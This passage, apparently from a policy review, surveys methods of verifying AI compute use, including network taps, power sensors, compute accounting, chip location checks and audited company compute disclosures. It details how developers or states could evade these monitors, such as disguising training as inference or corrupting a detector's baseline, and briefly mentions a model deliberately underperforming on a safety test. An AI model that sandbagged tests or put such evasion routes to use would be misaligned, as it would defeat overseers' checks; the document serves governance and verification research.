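This layer gives inspectors the clearest view of the computation, but they have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Those companies may answer to the government under inspection, which also has physical control of the chips. The security record of these technologies is mixed at best. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even on a secure chip, the software would need to reliably recognize model weights or data that the owner had disguised, which remains an open problem.

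Network taps would let inspectors check compute use without trusting the AI chips. A tap is a separate device that copies data passing between chips or servers. It would keep a random sample of this traffic, including the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. Inspectors would rerun some of these programs on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the traffic fits the declared workload. A large secret job should produce traffic that does not fit.

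Both sides have to trust the tap, and its position affects how hard it is to install and how much it reveals. Links between individual chips carry data at around a terabyte per second and often use proprietary designs, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap but reveal less. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a small sample. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner also has to provide the keys without exposing the data.

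The hardest problem, which Baker and colleagues describe as unsolved, is proving from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records evidence of the traffic, but leaves checking whether the workload follows the rules to other methods.

Analog sensors measure the physical effects of computing, such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. They show roughly how much computing the chips are doing but not what it is for. Inspectors would therefore also re-run random parts of the declared workloads, then compare the computing in all the declared workloads with the total that the sensors indicate. If the two are close, little computing capacity is left over for a large secret job.

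For this to work, inspectors have to trust the sensors and the computers used for re-execution, and make sure no hidden cables or generators supply extra power. One sensor per chip would give the best precision but could require millions of sensors. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Re-execution can also be fooled. A developer could write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed training data, so that re-running it gives the right result without any real training. Or the developer could add calculations it never performed to a declared workload and use the time for something else. Choi and colleagues' tests of data order and memory might expose some of these tricks, but they were not designed for malicious code.

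### A compute-accounting example

Comparing the compute that a cluster delivered with the compute that checked workloads explain is called compute accounting. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose sensors put a cluster's use over several months at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take 5%, so the true total is between 3.61 × 10^25 and 3.99 × 10^25. Inspectors have checked workloads that explain 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The unexplained amount is:

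at least: 3.61 × 10^25 − 3.4 × 10^25 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

at most: 3.99 × 10^25 − 3.4 × 10^25 = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If the measurements and checks are sound, an inspector could conclude that the cluster did not carry out a separate secret run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, during those months. The inspector could not rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted, or the start of a larger run that the owner planned to finish later. Two periods or two clusters, each with 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, would together be enough for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP.

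The gap is too large for the stated sensor error to explain, but it does not prove that the owner cheated, because it could come from recomputation. During training, chips often calculate intermediate results a second time because storing them would take too much memory. The standard formula for training compute does not count this repeated work, but the sensors detect it. If recomputation added 10% to the declared workloads, the total would be 3.74 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the sensors' range.

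Inspectors still need to limit how much recomputation they accept. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors always allowed an extra 50%, a developer that declared 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and did no recomputation could hide another 1.7 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum ratio in advance, though a strict one would make honest training less efficient.

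Inspectors could instead count the chip-hours used and compare them with how many the declared work should have taken. The 90-day run on 20,000 chips used 43.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. If inspectors assume that a competent developer reaches 50%, they will expect only about 34.6 million, and a fifth of an honest but inefficient developer's chip-hours will look suspicious. If they assume 40%, a developer that secretly reaches 50% can finish early and use the remaining 8.6 million chip-hours for another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilization high and offer honest developers technical help to reach it.

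Another approach is to compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared workload should produce. This could reveal that the chips were doing something else, but a developer might be able to run the declared job faster while imitating its usual pattern.

The 5% margin in the example is an assumption, and a real one could be much wider. A chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, and the number of operations it performs per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues list modeling these relationships among the main research problems.

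They suggest increasingly forceful responses to an ambiguous result like this one. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then check more workloads and interview more staff. If doubts remained, they could ask to see the code or, in an extreme case, demand that the owner shut down the cluster during the investigation. In the example, asking about recomputation and repeating a larger sample of the work would probably settle the matter.

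Any fixed margin becomes more serious as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP will be enough a year from now to match a model that takes 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent access to an ability forever. They see its role as overseeing the newest abilities so that governments can prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

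### Evidence from people

Whistleblower programs rely on the many people involved in large AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers might also notice a secret data center.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not identify a whistleblower. An employee could use a computer that both sides supervise to read the company's declarations about their own work, and say whether the declarations were true. Asylum and financial rewards could encourage people to speak. Inspectors would pay rewards only after confirming an allegation independently, because money also gives people a reason to invent one.

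Staff interviews could produce evidence even from people who do not intend to reveal anything. Inspectors would ask several employees narrow questions, such as when a job ran or who worked on it, and check whether the answers conflict with each other or with the declarations. A contradiction would show inspectors where to look, but it might only reflect a poor memory. Consistent answers would be reassuring only if inspectors could trust that the employees had not rehearsed them. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

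National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, through human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence, because agencies rarely want to reveal their sources. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. That interest is a better reason to expect a thorough search than to believe every accusation.

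These three layers need little new technology, so governments could use them first. They would also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because changing a chip's design or tampering with a sensor usually requires several people. But nobody knows how well the three layers would work against a state that limited a secret project to a few loyal employees. The number of potential witnesses could also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

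The layers also partly depend on one another. Chips that cannot run without a license, for instance, would help only after inspectors had found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, and that search would probably depend on satellite images and human sources.

### Finding hidden data centers

Compute accounting cannot detect work on a cluster that inspectors do not know about. Scher and Thiergart, like Shavit, recommend tracking chips from the factory. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers, because small ones are easy to disguise.

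Sales records are the first source of evidence in the system that Scher and colleagues propose. A country's authorities would obtain several years of records from chip makers and distributors and compare the buyers with the clusters that owners had declared. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records, to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check their serial numbers. Cameras could show whether anyone removed chips between visits.

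A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. An owner who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

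Records for existing chips have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 missing chips would be enough for ten 20,000-chip clusters. Epoch AI used public sources and focused on large sites, so governments with access to sales records should be able to find many more.

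Satellites can help find the biggest sites. Scher and colleagues note that large data centers give off a lot of heat and usually need visible power lines. But Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from others, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, while hundreds of ordinary data centers around the world draw more than 10. Twenty such sites could train a model together over long-distance links. Even if this cost 30% more than using a single site, a determined government could afford it.

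*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how an evader could hide groups of chips at sites that already use a lot of electricity. A group of 2,000 chips draws about 3.3 megawatts. The paper estimates that fewer than a thousand sites in the United States are large enough for this to be less than a fifth of their total use. Suppose an evader hides 20,000 chips at ten of 1,000 such sites. If inspectors visit a share *s* of the sites at random, then:

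chance of missing all ten ≈ (1 − *s*)^10

To reduce this to 5%, inspectors would have to visit about 260 sites, or 26% of the total. That is a lot of inspections, but not an impossible number for a major agreement. An evader could use smaller groups of chips, which fit into many more buildings, but would then need more sites. With 16 chips at each, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 130 sites, and more people would know the secret with each one.

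*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater site could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would have the best chance of noticing the site during construction, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. According to the paper, an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to use because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

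Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for suspicious sites only as supplements to the six layers. That seems right for clusters of a few thousand chips, where missing sales records or information from a supplier would probably reveal more than satellite images.

### Restricting connections between chips

For chips that inspectors have located, Scher and Thiergart favor a method of preventing large training runs that does not require access to code. Owners would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside.

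This design relies on a difference between training and inference. When many groups train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange the parameter changes each has calculated. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per change, each exchange is about 800 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 6,400 seconds, or nearly two hours, whereas ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds. A thousand-token answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, so the same connection could carry a great many answers.

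Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment, cameras and visits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than a year to introduce. However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange data much less often, so a limit that works now could later fail. The limit could also interfere with legitimate services that produce images or video. Chips limited to inference could still generate training data for a model elsewhere, and generating such data is a growing part of developing new models.

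Another proposal is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. While confirming that a cluster was running an approved workload, they would record its power use and network traffic. Later they could monitor only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. This would expose secrets less often, but any major update to the workload would require another visit.

### Checking secret models and data

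Re-execution and safety tests require access to the models, data and code that developers most want to protect. Inspectors could do this work in a trusted cluster, as in Shavit's scheme.

In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so the developer could not fake the results. The developer would control the room, checking everyone who left and perhaps using metal shielding to block radio signals, so that only a short answer would get out.

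How much a test could expose depends partly on the size of its answer. A model with 400 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains 6.4 trillion bits. A test that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals one bit, so inspectors could never copy the model that way. But if they can choose their questions freely, even one bit could reveal whether the developer uses a particular technique, so the developer would need some control over the kinds of tests. A few kilobytes of results would make a problem easier to understand, but might be enough to leak a valuable algorithm.

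Building a computer that both sides trust is also difficult. To repeat a training run accurately, inspectors may want the same type of chip as the developer used, but a chip from the developer's country could have a hidden flaw that changes the results. The inspectors could ask the developer to convert its code to run on other chips, then compare the results. Imitating the original chip in software would avoid the hardware problem, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this could take about 10,000 times as much computing.

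Confidential computing is designed to provide similar protection inside the chip. Both sides inspect a testing program, then supply encrypted data that only this program can read. The hardware runs the program, keeps the data hidden from both sides and signs the result. UK AISI's demonstration with Anthropic and OpenMined used this approach.

The chip could also show whether a company released the same model that an institute had tested. According to Scher and Thiergart, it could produce a hash of the weights and code during the test and another when the model is in use. If the two match, the model is the same. The test itself could still be poor, for example if the model deliberately did badly.

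This method was not ready for frontier models when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Cooperative companies can already use it to avoid revealing data to an evaluator they broadly trust. Relying on it between hostile governments would be much riskier, because one side controls the building and might spend years trying to break the chips' security.

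### A part for the institutes

Baker and colleagues give institutes a small role in their plan. They mention them in a list of open problems, as possible partners in pilot programs and as possible funders of research, alongside philanthropists and the US military research agency DARPA. The paper also suggests that NIST run a contest in which outside teams try to defeat the proposed systems.

Developers would pilot the methods and have the best available attackers test them before anyone manufactured devices in large numbers. This would avoid installing millions of sensors or taps before their weaknesses were found. In early 2025 most of the technical problems were receiving little or no work, though engineers have since built prototypes of some devices. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant devices that monitor AI chips, and expected to spend another $2 million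 to $10 million on related hardware. UK AISI's existing grants for outside research are larger than these sums combined.

A pilot would suit an institute quite well. The institute could ask a company to run a small training job on a public model, have one team hide extra work in it, and have another try to find it from power readings. The test would reveal no commercial secrets, and the institute would learn how wide the margin of error is. UK AISI already has security specialists and working relationships with developers, but it would need to hire people who know chip hardware, because most of its current work is on finished models.

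None of this would make an institute an inspector. A rival government would probably not accept the institute's verdict, but it might use an openly published verification method that its own experts had failed to break.

### Espionage, sabotage and concentrated power

A foreign government that secretly added a transmitter to a network tap could steal a model or its training data, and a hidden control could let it disrupt the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open design and watch the devices being made. Cluster owners could scan each device and take a random sample apart, and would allow only an agreed amount of information to leave the site. Inspectors would need protection too, such as seals that show whether the owner has opened a device.

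Chips that need a license are more dangerous, because whoever issues the licenses can shut down another country's AI. One safeguard would be to require several parties to agree before a license is refused. Another would be to let the chip owner's government issue the licenses and let the verifier only see them. The verifier would then learn about undeclared chips but could not turn them off.

Checking inference creates a privacy problem, because inspectors can reproduce a sample of a model's answers only if someone has kept the users' questions. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the records after a few days, letting large customers store their own, and exempting small customers. They estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, but a store of private conversations would be a target for thieves and governments. Scher and Thiergart also mention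 tracking the experts who could contribute to a secret project, which would intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

A government could use the same system to control research at home. The main safeguard is to monitor only very large amounts of computing and leave universities, small companies and individuals alone. But better algorithms will put pressure on governments to lower the threshold for monitoring. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of about 33 H100s. If an agreement covered clusters of that size, inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards, which would mean monitoring ordinary shops and homes.

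## Working prototypes and company compute accounts, 2026

In early 2025, few people were working on the technical problems behind the designs that Baker and colleagues collected. In May 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers to a workshop on these problems. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or machines. The methods they discussed included confidential computing, re-execution and analog sensors.

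Researchers have since tested several parts of a verification system, but nobody has shown a complete one working in a large data center. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a scheme that needs much less new hardware. Companies would publish regular accounts of what they use their chips for, and an outside auditor would check those accounts.

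### Detecting hidden training from electric current

An AI chip's power draw changes with the work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether these changes can reveal that an owner is training a model on a chip that is supposed to be idle or answering users. Kimpson measured the current supplied to a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and senses the current without an electrical connection.

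The detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm when the current looks different. Inspectors therefore don't need examples of forbidden training or a list of the tricks an owner might use. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, including alternating it with declared inference.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Short stretches of training, disguised or not | At least 99.9% flagged |
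| Episodes of training alternated with inference | All 188 detected |
| Typical (median) delay before detection | 3.0 seconds |
| False alarms during declared work | One in 8.8 hours |

These are strong results for a sensor that needs no access to the owner's code. The detector caught all 188 episodes, but one that missed 1.6% of such episodes would still do so about one time in twenty. The tester also chose the five disguises, whereas a determined owner could buy the same sensor and try new disguises until one worked.

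False alarms would be the first problem in a large cluster. If each chip in the 20,000-chip example had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get:

20,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,300 false alarms an hour

They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered them together. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about six chips would be in a false alarm at any moment, so a hidden job on 500 chips would stand out. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a software update that changed every chip's power draw could set off thousands at once. They would also need longer recordings first, because one false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate.

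A more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. If the recording is incomplete, false alarms make the fault obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later while raising no alarm on declared work, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault.

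Inspectors could prevent this by supervising the recording and checking the code the chips run during it, much as Scher and Thiergart suggested. The sensor can measure current without the owner's help, but inspectors would need some cooperation to interpret the measurements.

The detector also treats all training as forbidden and all inference as allowed, so it suits a pause on training but not a limit on the size of training runs. It would probably not detect an owner generating answers to train another model, because generating them is inference.

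### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography offers a way to check inference without measuring the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that Anthropic staff developed with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere. It addresses a problem for ordinary users, who pay for one model but cannot tell from the answers whether an intermediary service has substituted a cheaper one or an attacker has altered the text.

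The provider first commits to a model by publishing a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a zkSNARK to each answer. This is a short proof that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. If the provider used a different model, it could not produce a valid proof.

Confidential computing can support a similar claim, but the user has to trust the chip that signs it. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead, so it could be useful between parties that distrust each other's hardware. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one tool for checking whether companies follow rules on the pace of AI development.

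Safety institutes could have a more immediate use for the prototypes. A developer could commit to a model while an institute was testing it, then prove that its public service ran the same model.

But proofs cover only the answers they accompany. A company could prove a million answers while training something else on other chips, so anyone checking a rule on total compute would still need to account for the rest of the chips. A proof also does not show how the company made the model or whether it will be safe to use.

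### A design that can be fitted to existing data centers

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried to combine several methods into one system for rival governments. Cankaya published *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* as a working draft to get corrections before anyone builds the system and attacks it in a laboratory. The draft assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies work together to cheat, and the government checking them wants to steal their secrets.

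The system would work in four stages:

1. Network taps copy the data going into and out of the owner's AI servers.
2. The taps send the other government only signed hashes of this data. The owner keeps the data itself on site.
3. The other government picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed computer room.
4. Computers in the room re-execute the work and release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the model was an approved one.

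The owner cannot change the data afterward, because it would no longer match the hashes. Zero-knowledge proofs like the ones in FlashProve might eventually replace the sealed room.

Baker and colleagues struggled with how two hostile governments could trust the same chip. Cankaya tries to avoid the need for a shared chip. Each side would rely on its own simple processors, the devices would repeat each other's calculations, and the owner would get a copy of everything the taps sent out. Both sides would have to trust only simple analog parts, which people can inspect. People would also have to guard the equipment, because no seal or sensor is likely to stop a capable state from tampering with it unobserved. Guards and sensors would monitor who entered, what they touched, how the taps were wired, and whether the servers gave off suspicious radio or sound signals.

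The system is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the 20,000-chip cluster, at $30,000 a chip, 1% would be $6 million. The system should use parts that manufacturers already sell and take weeks or months to install. These are design goals, and no test has yet shown that a full system can meet them.

Cankaya's argument for random checks rests on the fact that a treaty member who cheats wants to remain undetected. Such a member has a reason to comply if:

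chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a government would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance just above 10% would in principle be enough to deter it. With repeated cheating, a 2% monthly chance of detection grows to about 38% over two years. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage might consider the gain larger than any penalty. It could also secretly practice on a copy of the system and use only the attacks that worked.

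A mismatch could result from cheating, but also from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but accepting every excuse would leave it unable to deter anyone. Cankaya therefore wants extensive tests to learn what ordinary errors look like, and a procedure for investigating any other errors that both sides accept in advance.

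Engineers have begun to test some supporting parts. The engineering firm Amodo, for example, has run a first test of memory wiping, which is meant to remove anything an owner has hidden in a chip's memory. This is much more limited than a test of the whole system against a well-funded attacker.

### Checks on a chip's location

Location checks are closer to commercial use than most of these methods because they also help enforce export controls. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips that American companies export. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that would let data center operators monitor their chips, including their approximate location.

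Optional software helps keep an inventory of chips, but someone who has smuggled a chip is unlikely to install it. A mandatory check would help more, especially if combined with the register of chips that Shavit's scheme needs. Even if inspectors knew where a chip was, neither measure would show them what it was doing.

### Why companies would publish compute accounts

The AI Futures Project wants companies to slow AI development, which it calls pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of doing this requires checking how companies use their chips, unless they switch the chips off.

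An auditor has to account for all of a company's compute to check a limit on research compute, and Lifland applies the same reasoning to rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promises to wait a month before its own researchers use a new model could keep the promise on the computers that auditors can see and break it on others. It could evade a rule requiring a safer but less efficient training method in the same way.

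Lifland has only medium confidence in the argument. It seems right for rules that a company has a strong reason to break, because using unmonitored chips is a simple way around them. For a rule that is easy for a company to follow, such as publishing a safety policy, full compute accounts would be excessive.

### The accounts step by step

One week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the accounts could work.

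**Logging.** The company records every workload in a database, along with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records which code and data the job used. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results will be used for training. It also keeps a transcript unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

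Each research job is also linked to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent, if any, that started it. These links matter because agents now launch much of the work. An auditor who found a large experiment could follow the links back to the job that caused it.

**Conversion to a common unit.** Companies use several kinds of chips, and an hour on a new one can do far more work than an hour on an old one. The company would convert all its chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 100,000 H100s, all for the same number of hours. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research takes:

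200,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 67% of the compute

If it counts as three, the share is:

300,000 ÷ 400,000 = 75%

Both figures could be honest, because the advantage of a new chip depends on the task. Readers could see the effect only if the company published its conversion rates.

**Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers then sort the work by whether it improves AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training better models, and running the internal inference that supports this work. They admit that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, broken equipment and new equipment not yet in use.

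The company would publish the split regularly, for example every two weeks, with an explanation of its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random with a higher chance of selection for projects that used more compute.

The sample is a good check on large mistakes. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, the chance that none of the 30 descriptions came from that tenth would be:

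0.9^30 ≈ 0.04, or 4%

If the mislabeled share were only 2%, the chance would be about 55%. The descriptions would also have to be honest enough for a reader to recognize the mistake.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the accounts in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. Companies would later move the accounts to financial reports or a new legal filing, where false statements would have more serious consequences.

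An independent auditor checks the published figures. The auditor can start by checking that logged and idle time add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A company with 300,000 chips has to account for about 100 million chip-hours every two weeks. If it leaves a job out of the log, it has to account for those hours in some other way, perhaps by reporting them as idle. Electricity readings could then show that the supposedly idle chips were working.

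### An example with 64% for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company that is not slowing down and one for a company that has moved compute to other uses.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
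| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the share of compute that goes to capabilities, which falls from 66% to 20%. The second row is small but important because when a company trains on its customers' conversations, the same computing earns money and improves the next model. Counting it only as serving customers would understate how much compute goes to research.

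The company in the second example still uses all its chips and could earn more from customers, which makes the proposal easier for a company to accept than a shutdown. But the extra revenue could pay for more chips. If the company tripled its total compute, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, which is close to the 66% in the example without pacing. A limit on the share therefore slows research less if the company keeps growing quickly.

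In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more lasting agreement. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

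The estimate depends on how quickly AI would otherwise improve and how much that improvement depends on compute, both of which are disputed. The case for the accounts does not depend on the estimate. A government could use the split to see whether research was taking over a company's compute, and would need it to enforce a cap like the one in the California bill of December 2026.

### How the accounts could be wrong

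Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat if companies used it to prove they were slowing down. They list seven ways to defeat it. Broadly, a company could keep work out of the logs or describe it falsely, use computing power outside the accounts, or classify research as something else.

Dean and Larsen worry about the last two partly because they can happen without anyone deciding to lie. If managers reward teams for keeping the capabilities figure low, researchers will tend to describe doubtful projects as safety work. A company may also come to rely on a partner's computers without counting them. Dean and Larsen propose that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Executives would then have a reason to investigate before signing, though a few employees might still hide a project from them.

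Dean and Larsen believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They do not specify in their summary what the 6% is a share of. It could be all the company's compute or only the part the company reports as capabilities research, and the difference is large.

A company with 300,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would deliver this much in two weeks at 40% utilization:

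300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.21 million seconds ≈ 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP

If the error is 6% of all compute, the amount in doubt is:

0.06 × 1.45 × 10^26 ≈ 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP

If it is 6% of a reported capabilities share of 20%, the amount is only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the first reading, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities could be using 21%. That would be a serious breach of a 15% cap, but still less than a third of the 66% in the example without pacing. Even with this error, accounts could show convincingly that a company had moved most of its compute away from research.

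They would be much worse at ruling out one forbidden training run. In about 14 weeks, the compute in doubt would equal the 90-day run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example. Over a year it would reach 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold in California's law. Much of the error would probably come from many small misclassified jobs, which a company could not easily combine into a single run, but an auditor who had only the totals could not distinguish those jobs from one large run.

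Cankaya similarly objects that, for checks between governments, the split between training and inference shows too little about what each model is or how people use it. The taps in Cankaya's design would therefore record evidence of every workload. That is probably necessary for a treaty between the United States and China. A domestic auditor is in a better position, because they can read the company's logs, question its staff and rely on courts to punish false statements.

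Kimpson's sensor could support the accounts by showing whether chips listed as idle or serving customers were in fact training. It could not check the whole split, however. Dean and Larsen count a model generating answers for its own reinforcement learning as capabilities research, but this work is inference and may look much the same to a current sensor as serving customers.

### What could be used now

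Much of the proposal could start without new chips, using tools that companies already have. Companies need records of who uses their chips in order to schedule work and bill customers, although those records may be less detailed than Dean and Larsen want. Auditors could compare the records with chip purchases and electricity bills, visit sites and interview employees.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that such methods would be enough to enforce an international slowdown. Inspectors would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks, and would have access to digital records and hardware. It compares running an unapproved training job without the inspectors noticing to getting a plane off a runway unseen by air traffic control.

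*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that technical verification tools are not ready. If governments agreed to a training pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check for cheating. Better tools would let the data centers run again, making a treaty less costly and more likely.

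These views differ mainly over how much access governments would accept. Inspectors who could read every log and question every engineer would probably catch a large training run at a declared site. But neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access to its best laboratories. The new devices are meant to replace some of that access, so they matter more between rivals than between a company and its own government.

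Checks on inference are likely to mature before checks on training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* showed that re-execution can reproduce a model's answers exactly on Nvidia chips. Checks on training still have to allow for numerical differences. Some researchers therefore want to begin by letting monitored chips run only approved models and barring them from training new ones. AI 2040, a plan for an international slowdown, recommends this order.

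Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that this kind of verification is useful but warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. Inference-only verification could support a global pause on training. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder, but would allow some training to continue. Governments that would never agree to a complete pause might accept a limit, and they would then need verification methods that few people had worked on.

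Current sensors could be ready for trials on a few server racks fairly soon, since the parts are simple and Kimpson has published the code. Network taps will take longer because someone has to build the complete system and let skilled attackers try to break it. Chips with security features that hostile governments can trust are years away. Cankaya notes that new AI hardware takes years to produce and that nobody yet knows how to prove an advanced chip contains no hidden changes.

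### What an institute would need to act as auditor

Lifland wants third-party auditors to check the accounts, "ideally with government support". A safety institute already handles companies' secrets and has technical staff, which would help it do this work, but auditing all of a company's chips is very different from testing a finished model.

If six companies each published accounts every two weeks, an auditor would have to check 156 reports a year. Even UK AISI, the largest institute, would have to recruit specialists in data centers, chip performance and financial records. Auditors could automate much of the routine checking, but somebody would still have to decide whether a doubtful project was safety research.

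An institute would also need a right to see complete logs, purchase records and power data, including those for rented computers. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company could end the audit as soon as the auditor found something embarrassing, and UK AISI could also lose early access to that company's models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out wider conditions for effective audits of AI companies. They include many more qualified auditors, credible oversight of those auditors, clear rules on who is liable for mistakes, and incentives that reach every leading company, including those abroad. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organization, including models used only internally. A compute account would help by showing the auditor how much internal use there was to examine.

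The same proposal grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels", to make clear what each kind of audit can and cannot establish. Compute accounts would benefit from similar grades, so that readers can tell whether an auditor compared the logs with independent power readings or only checked that the company's percentages added up.

For most institutes, supervising private auditors would be more realistic than doing all the audits themselves. An institute could publish standard conversion rates for chips, write rules for borderline research projects and repeat a few audits each year to check the results. This is close to the measurement work that CAISI and the Network already do. The companies that signed the White House accord are already due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, though to check their safety controls, not their compute.

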